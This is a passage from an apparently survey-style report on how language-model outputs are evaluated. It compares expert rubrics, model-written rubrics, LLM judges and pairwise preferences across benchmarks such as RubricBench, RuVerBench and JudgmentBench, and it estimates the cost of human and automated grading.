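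For the essays, the researchers compared three ways of presenting the separate criteria. The judge scored all of them in one request in the first version and each in its own request in the second. The third also used separate requests but added background and three example essays, one each with high, medium and low human scores. With GPT-4o, the third version agreed best with human scores on every quality, and most of the gains were significant. For word choice on one set of essays, Kendall's tau rose from 0.44 in the first version to 0.55 in the third. Llama's gains were less consistent, and on one set of essays the examples sometimes made its results worse.

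For responses to instructions, nearly all of the gain came from checking each requirement in a separate request. When GPT-4o checked all the requirements together, it tended to answer "yes" to every question, and its tau was 0.17. Its tau was 0.46 when it checked them separately and 0.47 when it was also given examples. The examples concerned different instructions with different requirements, so they could do little to help it judge the response being checked.

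These results seem to conflict with Han and Kim's, but the two studies used different kinds of examples. Huynh and colleagues used essays that people had scored, which showed the judge where people set the standard. Han and Kim's examples showed only what the judges already agreed on. A small set of human labels may therefore be more useful than any amount of rewriting without them. Han and Kim similarly suggest using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what they mean.

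Huynh and colleagues also found that more complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people, and that splitting a judgement into criteria did not reliably raise it. On the essays with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o mostly did better when it scored separate qualities. On the other two sets, it mostly did better when it gave one overall score than when it scored the separate qualities in a single request. For responses to instructions, overall ratings had a tau of 0.54, higher than any version with separate requirements. The researchers scored those versions by the share of requirements a response met, which gives trivial and essential requirements equal weight.

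### When a model writes the rubric

HealthBench needed 262 physicians, a need that could be reduced by having a language model write the criteria too. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that models' criteria usually corresponded to human ones such as coherence and fluency. Each model applied its own criteria fairly consistently, but different models agreed less with one another. When the models used people's rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations. The correlation was lowest, below 0.3, on summaries of biomedical research, where factual knowledge mattered most.

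*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written criteria on specific requests. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses, with human preferences recorded in earlier datasets. For each request, experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. The judges had to pick the preferred response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven judges.

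| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Random guessing would score 50%, and some judges scored below that because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose misleading pairs, such as those in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, and newer models may write better rubrics. The test also treats people's preferences as the correct answers, although preferences and rubric scores can differ for good reasons.

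More computation did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it wrote for each request, up to 32, but reached 75% with two criteria drawn at random from the experts' rubric. The five rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria these methods produced matched nothing on the experts' lists.

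Models were especially likely to miss requirements that the request did not state. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so it rewarded a response that made up a 3% rate and penalised one that asked. On safety questions, most methods that relied on a model's own rubric picked the right response less than 40% of the time. With the experts' rubrics, which stated when a response should refuse, accuracy was around 90%.

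### When a model applies the rubric

Even with the experts' rubrics, the judges in RubricBench made the wrong choice at least about 15% of the time. Sometimes they identified a failure and ignored it. One rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that a response lacked this, but chose that response for its better explanation. HealthBench avoids this error because its judge only assesses individual criteria, and a fixed formula combines the results.

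Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how well judges make those single decisions on long outputs. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion. Some outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens. Others are records of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks in many steps), and these records average about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81). The team then settled the differences. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case.

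The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged research reports best, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 judged coding records best, at 89.4%. People's own labels scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a person.

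These figures are much better than HealthBench's, partly because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that asked for a subjective preference. They also trained the labellers. The results therefore apply to criteria that are already clear, and a rubric that keeps only such criteria loses some of the nuance its writers wanted to capture.

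The remaining errors were mainly judges accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case, a user asked a coding assistant for a secret key from a file. Hidden instructions told the assistant never to reveal such keys or mention this rule. It refused, but explained that a rule prevented it from sharing the key. The criterion was that the assistant must not reveal its instructions, but the judge passed the response because it had protected the key.

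The three leading judges made mostly different mistakes, with their sets of errors overlapping on average by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding records. Combining judges should therefore correct some errors, but Han and Kim's results suggest that agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right.

A judge with high average accuracy can also perform poorly on the cases that matter most. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,486 single decisions about following instructions into easy ones, on which four judges agreed after a second look, and hard ones, on which they still disagreed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy cases and 56% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard cases, with 85%, but it had helped to decide the reference labels. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not, scored 83%. The reference labels matched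 people's on 85% of a sample, so small differences between the best judges mean little. If two strong models differ mainly in borderline responses, a judge's accuracy on easy cases is a poor guide to whether it will rank them correctly.

Evaluators have some control over these errors. In Peng and colleagues' tests, putting four or five criteria about a coding record into one request saved money but lowered every judge's score, often by more than 10 points. For research reports, the effect was small and mixed. An instruction to be strict raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-27B on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2, so a prompt that helps one judge may harm another. Taking a majority vote of three to five answers from the same judge helped, but further votes added little because they cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time.

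## Rubric scores against pairwise preferences in legal work: JudgmentBench

A rubric can rank outputs badly even if every judge applies it correctly, because its criteria may not cover what makes one output better than another. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with pairwise preferences by having practising lawyers evaluate legal documents both ways. The pairwise comparisons matched the intended order of quality much more closely than the rubric scores did, and each took less than half as long. But most of the lawyers' preference for the better documents was linked to length.

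### The documents and the lawyers

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal assignments from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Sixteen concern business transactions, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The other 14 concern litigation, such as preparing questions for prospective jurors. Experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

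Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 documents for each task at each level, so the results would not depend on a single unusually good or bad one. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared some of the documents in pairs. It preferred the excellent version to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good version to the intermediate one 67 times. Making the levels easier to tell apart might have made the comparisons trivial.

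The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and volunteered as a public service, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited and paid the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level, and either scored them all with the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in about 242 hours, which the researchers value at $48,500.

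### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn many preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength, p. The probability that item A beats item B is:

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the excellent, good and intermediate levels have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The model then predicts that excellent beats good in 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%, of comparisons and beats intermediate in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. An evaluator starts with the observed choices and uses a program to find the strengths that make them most probable. If every item is compared with every other item equally often, counting wins gives the same order. The model matters more when some pairs are compared more often than others, because it accounts for the strength of each item's opponents.

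Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' choices for each task, about 17 for each pair of levels, and ranked the three levels by strength. For the rubrics, they ranked the levels by average score. They then measured how well each ranking matched the intended order with Spearman's rank correlation. For three items without ties, this is:

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in position) / 4

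A perfect match gives a correlation of 1. Swapping excellent and good moves each by one place, which gives 1 − (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. A completely reversed ranking gives 1 − (4 + 0 + 4) / 4 = −1, and random rankings average 0.

Across the 30 tasks, the mean correlation was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics, a difference of 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021). The number of tasks in which each method ordered two levels correctly is easier to interpret. Guessing would get about 15 of 30 right.

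| Correct order | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

### Why the gap is smaller for single judgements

JudgmentBench also reports a win rate, which measures single judgements without pooling them. Lawyers comparing two documents chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with rubrics, the one from the higher level scored higher 54.2% of the time, with each tie counted as half. The gap is only 12.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

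The gap between the correlations looks much larger because pooling cancels random errors. If 17 lawyers independently have a 66.9% chance of choosing the better document, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Pooling turns a gap of 13 points into one of 29. The study averaged rubric scores instead of taking a vote, but averaging has a similar effect. Correlation also widens the gap because its scale runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

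The correlation is more relevant to a benchmark that pools many judgements, and the win rate to someone ranking a few documents once. A law firm that asked one lawyer to compare two drafts would get the intended answer only about two times in three.

Single preferences were not very consistent either. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents. We would expect about this much agreement if each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, since 0.669² + 0.331² is 0.557. The pooled ranking was accurate because it combined the preferences of many lawyers, even though each lawyer was not very reliable.

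Yang and colleagues point out that adding more rubric scores brings the average closer to the order that the rubric itself tends to produce. If that order is wrong, the raters share the error, and pooling their scores cannot correct it.

### Two explanations for the advantage

One possible reason for the result is that comparing is easier than scoring. A lawyer can see that one memo analyses a clause more thoroughly than another without deciding how many points each deserves. The win rate was higher for comparisons at every level of experience, including among lawyers with three years or less, which supports this explanation.

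The other possibility is that lawyers recognise qualities they cannot list, such as persuasive force or strategic judgement. A rubric directs their attention away from these and towards the listed criteria.

Researchers in other fields often use pairwise comparison for this reason. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of such comparisons and describe the method as especially useful for qualities that are hard to define. In education, researchers have used it to measure how well students understand a concept. In Brazil, a team estimated the value of cabinet posts by showing 142 legislators pairs of ministries and asking which their party would prefer.

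The most experienced lawyers gained the least from comparisons, whereas one would expect them to gain the most if unlisted qualities were the main explanation. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order 55.7% of the time with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years' experience matched it 74.3% of the time with comparisons and 55.5% with rubrics. Perhaps the senior lawyers cared less about the qualities named in the prompts, or were less impressed by long documents.

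The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to these documents. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that excellent and intermediate documents received on each criterion, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent document received more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. Of the 84 criteria the researchers examined from five of the rubrics, four-fifths matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, usually completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a memo covers the required points will miss much of the difference between adequate and excellent judgement.

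The ties may also have occurred because Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the ten passages from the reference documents that were most similar to the task prompt. If a criterion required a fact from elsewhere in those documents, versions at every level would probably have omitted it.

### The effect of length

The prompts for higher quality also produced longer documents, so a lawyer who always chose the longer one would often have matched the intended order. To measure the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality documents in 300 comparisons to make them the longer ones, and lawyers from the original study judged the new pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, with lawyers now choosing the weaker document more often than not.

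The two win rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of length. Let Q be the advantage an excellent document gets from everything except length, and L the advantage a document gets from being longer, both in percentage points above 50%:

Q + L = 70.3 − 50 = 20.3

Q − L = 43.7 − 50 = −6.3

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for 13.3 / 20.3, or about 66%, of the original advantage. This assumes that being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it.

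The lawyers were not necessarily biased, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions and include more of the reasoning. But the test makes the main result much harder to interpret. If the intended order largely follows length, a method that rewards length will look accurate, and a rubric that ignores length will look inaccurate even if it measures the legal content well. The reversal test covered only preferences, so it does not show how length affects rubric scores.

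The speed of the comparisons raises the same concern. Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two legal documents, some of which relied on source material of more than 100 pages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers may have used shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

### Artificial quality levels

JudgmentBench measured rubric scores and pairwise preferences against the quality level requested in the prompt, but asking a model for an excellent memo doesn't guarantee a better one. A lawyer who correctly preferred a "good" version to an "excellent" one would have been marked wrong. GPT-5.4's check of the levels doesn't rule out this problem, because it also used pairwise comparisons, and levels that a pairwise judge can tell apart may favour the pairwise method.

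The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but indecisive. The researchers then generated documents with mixed levels of these qualities, and GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs by both methods. Its win rate was 58% for comparisons and 45% for rubrics, a gap similar to that between neighbouring levels in the original documents. The advantage of comparisons therefore does not seem to depend on all the qualities changing together, at least for this judge.

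One model wrote every document, so the differences between levels may not resemble those between different models or between human lawyers. And with only three levels per task, one swapped pair can lower a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics failed to distinguish these levels, but much weaker evidence that preferences generally measure legal quality better than rubrics do.

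### Language-model judges

Yang and colleagues also gave the documents to eight language-model judges. All eight had a higher win rate with comparisons than with rubrics. The table shows results for the lawyers and five of these models.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
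| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. This doesn't show that it judges legal work better, because the order came from instructions to another Claude model, and one Claude model may be good at recognising what another produces when told to be excellent. The small model GPT-5.4 mini also matched the order more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it may have relied more on appearance, since surface features such as word count and the number of headings predicted its choices better than GPT-5.4's.

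With rubrics, most of the judges in the table did worse than guessing. One reason, seen in GPT-5.4's scores, is that better documents lost more points for faults. On average, GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent documents 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for meeting criteria, which is the intended order. But it also took off 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the penalties, it would have put excellent documents above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

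The penalties may still have been right, since longer documents have more room for errors and a client would want to know about them. Removing the penalties to match the intended order might make the rubric a worse measure of quality. For the lawyers' scores, removing them made little difference.

Other evidence suggests that language-model judges are easier to mislead when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of two chatbot responses each of four open models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more confident, long-winded or flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the rewritten response overtook the other in only about 9% of cases.

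In another test, the researchers gave judges two responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. When the judges scored each response separately, the two scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. In pairwise comparisons, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the instructions allowed ties. When judges have to compare responses, they may look for any difference, including one they were told to ignore.

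These results support the worry about length in JudgmentBench, but they don't show that rubrics are better. Tripathi and colleagues compared pairwise choices with overall scores, not with scores from a list of criteria. The judges were also models from 2024, two of them very small. And a score that rarely changes when the style changes may also fail to reflect small differences in substance, which matter in a benchmark of similar models.

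### When comparisons take longer

Lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document with a rubric, more than twice as long as they took to compare two. Rubric scoring takes longer because it requires separate decisions, as behaviour labelling does in ABC-Eval. But comparing every pair of k documents takes k(k − 1) / 2 comparisons, which grows much faster than the k rubric scores needed to score each document once.

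| Documents | Time for rubric scores | Comparisons | Time for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 minutes | 3 | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 24 minutes | 10 | 19 minutes |
| 6 | 28 minutes | 15 | 29 minutes |
| 10 | 47 minutes | 45 | 86 minutes |
| 40 | 3.2 hours | 780 | 25 hours |

Pairwise comparison stops being faster than rubric scoring at about six documents per task. JudgmentBench had only three, so its timings favour pairwise comparison.

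Evaluators can avoid the rapid growth by comparing only some of the pairs and using the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest. Kinnear and colleagues found that collecting ten times as many comparisons as items is generally enough for reliable scores. For 40 documents, that means 400 comparisons, or 12.8 hours at the lawyers' pace. Even 200 comparisons, with each document appearing in only ten, would take 6.4 hours. This is still twice as long as scoring each document once with a rubric, although a careful evaluator would want more than one rubric score per document.

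Some researchers try to reduce the number of comparisons further by using earlier results to choose the next pair, for example by matching items that seem close in quality. This can inflate estimates of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences instead of error. Kinnear and colleagues found that the usual estimate averaged 0.92 in datasets with pairs chosen this way, compared with 0.85 in others with a similar number of comparisons per item.

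Raters may also work more slowly than these lawyers on larger sets. In JudgmentBench, each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so after the first comparison they had only one new document to read. If raters received random pairs from a set of 40, most comparisons would involve two new documents.

A benchmark that only needs to rank models can use comparisons more efficiently. Evaluators can compare different pairs of models on different prompts, and each choice adds evidence about both models. The number of comparisons needed then depends mainly on how many models there are and how close they are in quality, not on the number of outputs.

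### What rubrics still offer

If a lawyer chooses one contract summary over another, a developer can't tell from that choice alone whether the losing summary missed a deadline, misread a clause or was just hard to follow. A rubric gives a result for each criterion, so another lawyer can check whether the summary really missed the deadline. Yang and colleagues therefore still see value in rubrics for diagnosis and auditing, even though their own rubrics ranked the documents badly.

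Pairwise preferences are only relative, so the winner of a comparison may still be unfit to send to a client. A rubric can include a requirement that every document must meet. It can also score a new model's output on its own, whereas a pairwise benchmark has to compare that output with existing ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by using a rubric to guide lawyers' attention before they make an overall comparison. Researchers could also start with lawyers' preferences and look for criteria that explain them. The study tested neither idea, but its data are public, so researchers could try new rubrics on the same documents.

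### Removing criteria that judges can't apply consistently

Another approach is to keep the rubric and remove its least useful criteria. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, present a method that does this and test it on JudgmentBench, among other datasets. It first looks for criteria on which language-model judges often disagree. Each criterion receives a score:

measurability = (outputs on which all judges agree + 1) / (outputs judged + 2)

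Suppose three judges apply two criteria to ten documents. If they all agree on nine documents for the first criterion and seven for the second, the measurability scores are 10 / 12, or 0.83, and 8 / 12, or 0.67. At the strictest cut-off the researchers tried, 0.80, the method would keep only the first criterion.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every output, which becomes less likely as the number of outputs grows. If three judges each make independent errors on 4.5% of decisions, they will all agree on a given output about 87% of the time, but on all of ten outputs only about 25% of the time and on all of 20 about 6%. With that many outputs, the earlier method would therefore discard most criteria, including good ones.

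On JudgmentBench, Chen and colleagues compared the majority label of the language-model judges with the lawyers' labels. Dropping criteria below the 0.80 cut-off raised kappa from 0.604 to 0.743. But a criterion's measurability correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well the judges matched the lawyers on it. The correlations were 0.589 and 0.558 in two sets of financial tasks, where the reference labels came from a language model instead of people. Agreement between models apparently predicts another model's labels better than a lawyer's, which fits Han and Kim's finding that judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people.

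The judges were also more lenient than the lawyers, marking criteria as met between 55.6% and 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1%. The method cannot detect such an error if all the judges make it.

The second part of the method selects the criteria that best distinguish between outputs. The idea comes from the design of school exams, where a question that everyone answers correctly can't be used to tell who knows more. If a share P of outputs meets a criterion, its usefulness is roughly proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when half the outputs pass, 0.09 when 90% do and 0 when all do. This measure would give little weight to many of the criteria on which JudgmentBench's documents tied.

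On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way reproduced a ranking about as well as 131 chosen at random, which would greatly reduce the cost of grading. But that ranking came from other criteria in the same rubrics, not from people's preferences. If the full rubric ranks documents badly, a shorter one that reproduces its ranking will too.

Chen and colleagues report that the average score on JudgmentBench rose with each quality level, but that the ranking of documents within a task remained unreliable. They did not test whether their selected criteria matched the lawyers' preferences better than the full rubrics did. They also acknowledge that filtering cannot add a quality missing from the original list, so a rubric with no criterion for persuasive force will still lack one.

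## What grading costs: RAND's automated graders and expert time

The lawyers' time in JudgmentBench was worth about $48,500, and few teams could spend that much on every benchmark they build. Cost is therefore one of the main arguments for replacing people with language-model judges. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and cost of such judges and found that people without specialist training cost at least 1,500 times as much as a language model for the same grading.

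### Five grader designs

Dev and colleagues tested automated graders on four sets of outputs that people had already scored. The first was 235 persuasive essays by school students, scored from 1 to 6 overall. The second was 48 answers to specialised biology questions, which biologists had checked against lists of 1 to 22 required points. The third was 70 records of language models trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6. The fourth was 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 for how far the model complied.

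They compared five designs:

- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the whole rubric and gives a score in one request.
- **Separate items:** the grader decides on each required point in its own request, and a program adds up the results.
- **Split criteria:** another model divides the rubric into weighted criteria, which the grader then scores.
- **Rewritten rubric:** another model adds detailed rules, examples and a description of an expert for the grader to imitate.
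- **Optimised prompt:** a program repeatedly revises the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The error is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. If an expert gives a record 5 on a 0-to-6 scale and the grader gives it 4, the error is 1/6, or about 17%. The table shows the errors with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The separate-items and split-criteria designs suit different kinds of rubric, so each dataset has results for only one of them.

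| Dataset | Single rubric | Separate items | Split criteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | – | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | – | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 8.6% | – | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | – | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |

The single rubric, the cheapest design, had the lowest error or came very close to it. Weaker models sometimes had lower error with a more expensive design. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers, for example, fell from 26.3% with the single rubric to 15.5% with separate items.

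Some of the complex designs may have failed because of bad prompts. With the optimised prompt, four of the five models had the same error on the DNA orders, 18.8%. Different models rarely make identical errors, so the prompt may have led all four to give nearly every record the same score.

The report's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, but those graders used the same rubrics with weaker models. On the DNA orders, the error was 12.9% for the small model GPT-4.1 nano and 3.8% for GPT-4.1. On the harmful requests, it was 34.6% for Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, and 9.8% for GPT-4.1. These results show that stronger models grade better than weaker ones, but they don't show that a rubric is better than no rubric.

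The essay rubric also uses one overall score and describes each level in phrases such as "outstanding critical thinking". It is therefore holistic, and the essay results come from automating an overall judgement. Only the biology rubric is clearly a list of separate criteria.

### A comparison with six people

To compare the models with people, Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants score 47 different essays each. Three research assistants, who had taken no more than introductory college biology, each scored all 48 biology answers. All six earned $60 an hour.

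| Task | One person | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | 5 hours, $300 | 10 seconds, $0.19 |
| 48 biology answers | 4 hours, $240 | 16 seconds, $0.16 |

Scoring an essay cost $6.38 with a person and less than half a cent with the model. Dev and colleagues estimated that online workers would cost about $16 an hour, including fees. If those workers graded as fast as the people in the study, they would still cost about 400 times as much as the model. Even if the timings were far off, the gap would be very large, so six people are enough to support the claim about cost.

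The study is too small to support a general claim about accuracy. On the essays, the model's error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, its error was 5.3 points lower in a simple comparison, but the difference shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for differences between individual graders. Dev and colleagues describe the accuracy on biology as equivalent, but the study could easily miss a real difference. By their calculation, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points on essays and 8 on biology.

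Even with more essays, three assistants from one institution couldn't represent non-expert graders in general. The pilot also didn't time any experts. It suggests that a model can replace graders like these assistants when expert scores are available to check it against, but the $0.19 doesn't include the cost of those scores.

### When rules pay for themselves

Rules have a large fixed cost and a small cost per label, whereas human judgement costs roughly the same for each new label. Let F be the cost of writing and validating the rules, h the cost of a human label and r the cost of a rule-based one. For n labels, people cost nh and rules cost F + nr. The two are equal when:

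n = F / (h − r)

Suppose a team spends $20,000 on a rubric and its validation. Labelling a response would cost $6 with people, and applying the whole rubric to it costs 2 cents with a language-model judge. The break-even point is 20,000 / (6 − 0.02), or about 3,340 labels. If the benchmark has 500 responses per model, the team recovers the $20,000 during the seventh run.

The price of automated labels barely affects the break-even point. If they were free, the team would still need 3,333 labels to break even, and if they cost ten times as much, it would need about 3,450. The price of human labels matters far more, and it varies widely between research projects. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, two English tutors each received $70.50 for rating 60 short essays, or about $1.18 an essay.

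GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and presentations, is at the other extreme. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that an expert's first review of a task's outputs took 109 minutes on average. They value this time at $86, using median wages for each occupation, and note that experienced professionals would probably charge more. JudgmentBench's figures imply about $200 an hour for lawyers, compared with $47 for GDPval's experts.

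The table shows how the break-even point changes if F stays at $20,000 and r at 2 cents.

| Human graders | Cost per label | Labels to break even | Runs of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tutors (*iRULER*) | $1.18 | about 17,200 | 35 |
| Administrative assistants (Dev and colleagues) | $6.38 | about 3,140 | 7 |
| Professionals (Patwardhan and colleagues) | $86 | about 230 | 1 |

Rules therefore save the most money where human judgement is most expensive. But rubrics for expert subjects also tend to be expensive, so F would probably rise with h.

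If people apply the rules, r can exceed h, as it did in ABC-Eval and JudgmentBench. When it does, a team never recovers the cost of the rules, however many labels it needs.

### The cost of writing a rubric

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve images, such as reading blueprints or X-rays. An expert spent 3 to 8 hours on each task, assembling the input files, solving the task and writing a rubric, which had 71 criteria on average. For all 200 tasks, that comes to 600 to 1,600 hours, or roughly $28,000 to $76,000 at the GDPval experts' average wage. Only part of this belongs in F, because a benchmark that relied on overall judgement would also need tasks and input files.

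Validating the judge also takes expert time. Singh and colleagues had three experts independently grade one output for each of 50 tasks, to compare the judge's labels with the experts' labels.

Language models could reduce F by writing the rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers, then reviewed a model's rubrics. They considered all the model's rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. But on average, the language-model judge scored answers 6.4 percentage points higher than people did, and the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.54). It is also easier for a rubric to win approval than to identify the better response. RubricBench found that models' rubrics did much worse than experts' at identifying the better response.

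### Revision, audits and replacement

The break-even formula assumes that a team writes its rules once and never checks them again. To include upkeep, the team can add the cost of revisions to F and the cost of audits to r. Suppose it has people check 25 of the 500 labels in each run, at $6 each. That costs $150 per run, or 30 cents per label. If it also spends $5,000 on one revision of the rubric, the break-even point becomes:

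(20,000 + 5,000) / (6 − 0.02 − 0.30) = about 4,400 labels

The rubric now pays for itself in the ninth run instead of the seventh. If the leading models reach nearly perfect scores after eight runs, the team will have to replace the benchmark before the rubric has saved any money.

Rubrics can lose much of their value quickly. Singh and colleagues tested four models from the previous generation, and all four reliably passed 6,396 of the 14,284 criteria, or 45%. Four newer models scored above 95% on these criteria, which are therefore little help in telling which of the newer models is better. Singh and colleagues still use them to check whether a model has lost abilities, but base the headline score on the remaining criteria.

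Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of models, has had to replace whole benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes version 4.0 of the firm's main index, which dropped three tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. One of the replacements was GDPval-AA, the firm's own version of GDPval. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GDPval-AA no longer counts towards the index in version 5.0.1, though the firm still runs it. The firm has also replaced GDPval-AA's judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with a panel of models. A new judge can shift scores even if the tasks and outputs stay the same, so evaluators have to validate it.

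Pairwise comparisons may need replacing less often. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate has no fixed upper limit, because evaluators can compare new models with a stronger opponent when the old one becomes too easy to beat. Evaluators may still need harder tasks if the outputs become too good for judges to tell apart.

### Cheaper questions for people

A team can also save money by changing how it collects people's opinions. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared six methods, four that produce scores and two that collect spoken or written comments. Twenty people, five for each scoring method, judged eight texts by four language models on ten qualities such as correctness and readability. The researchers estimated how many people each method would need to detect differences between the texts. Their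 cost estimates assume pay of €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no criteria | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best and worst of four texts | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

By these estimates, ratings would cost 3% as much as pairwise comparisons. Most of the difference comes from the number of people needed, which is very uncertain because the researchers estimated it from only five people per method. Pairwise comparisons also take longer because they require more decisions. Eight texts form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on ten qualities takes 280 decisions, while rating each text on the same qualities takes 80.

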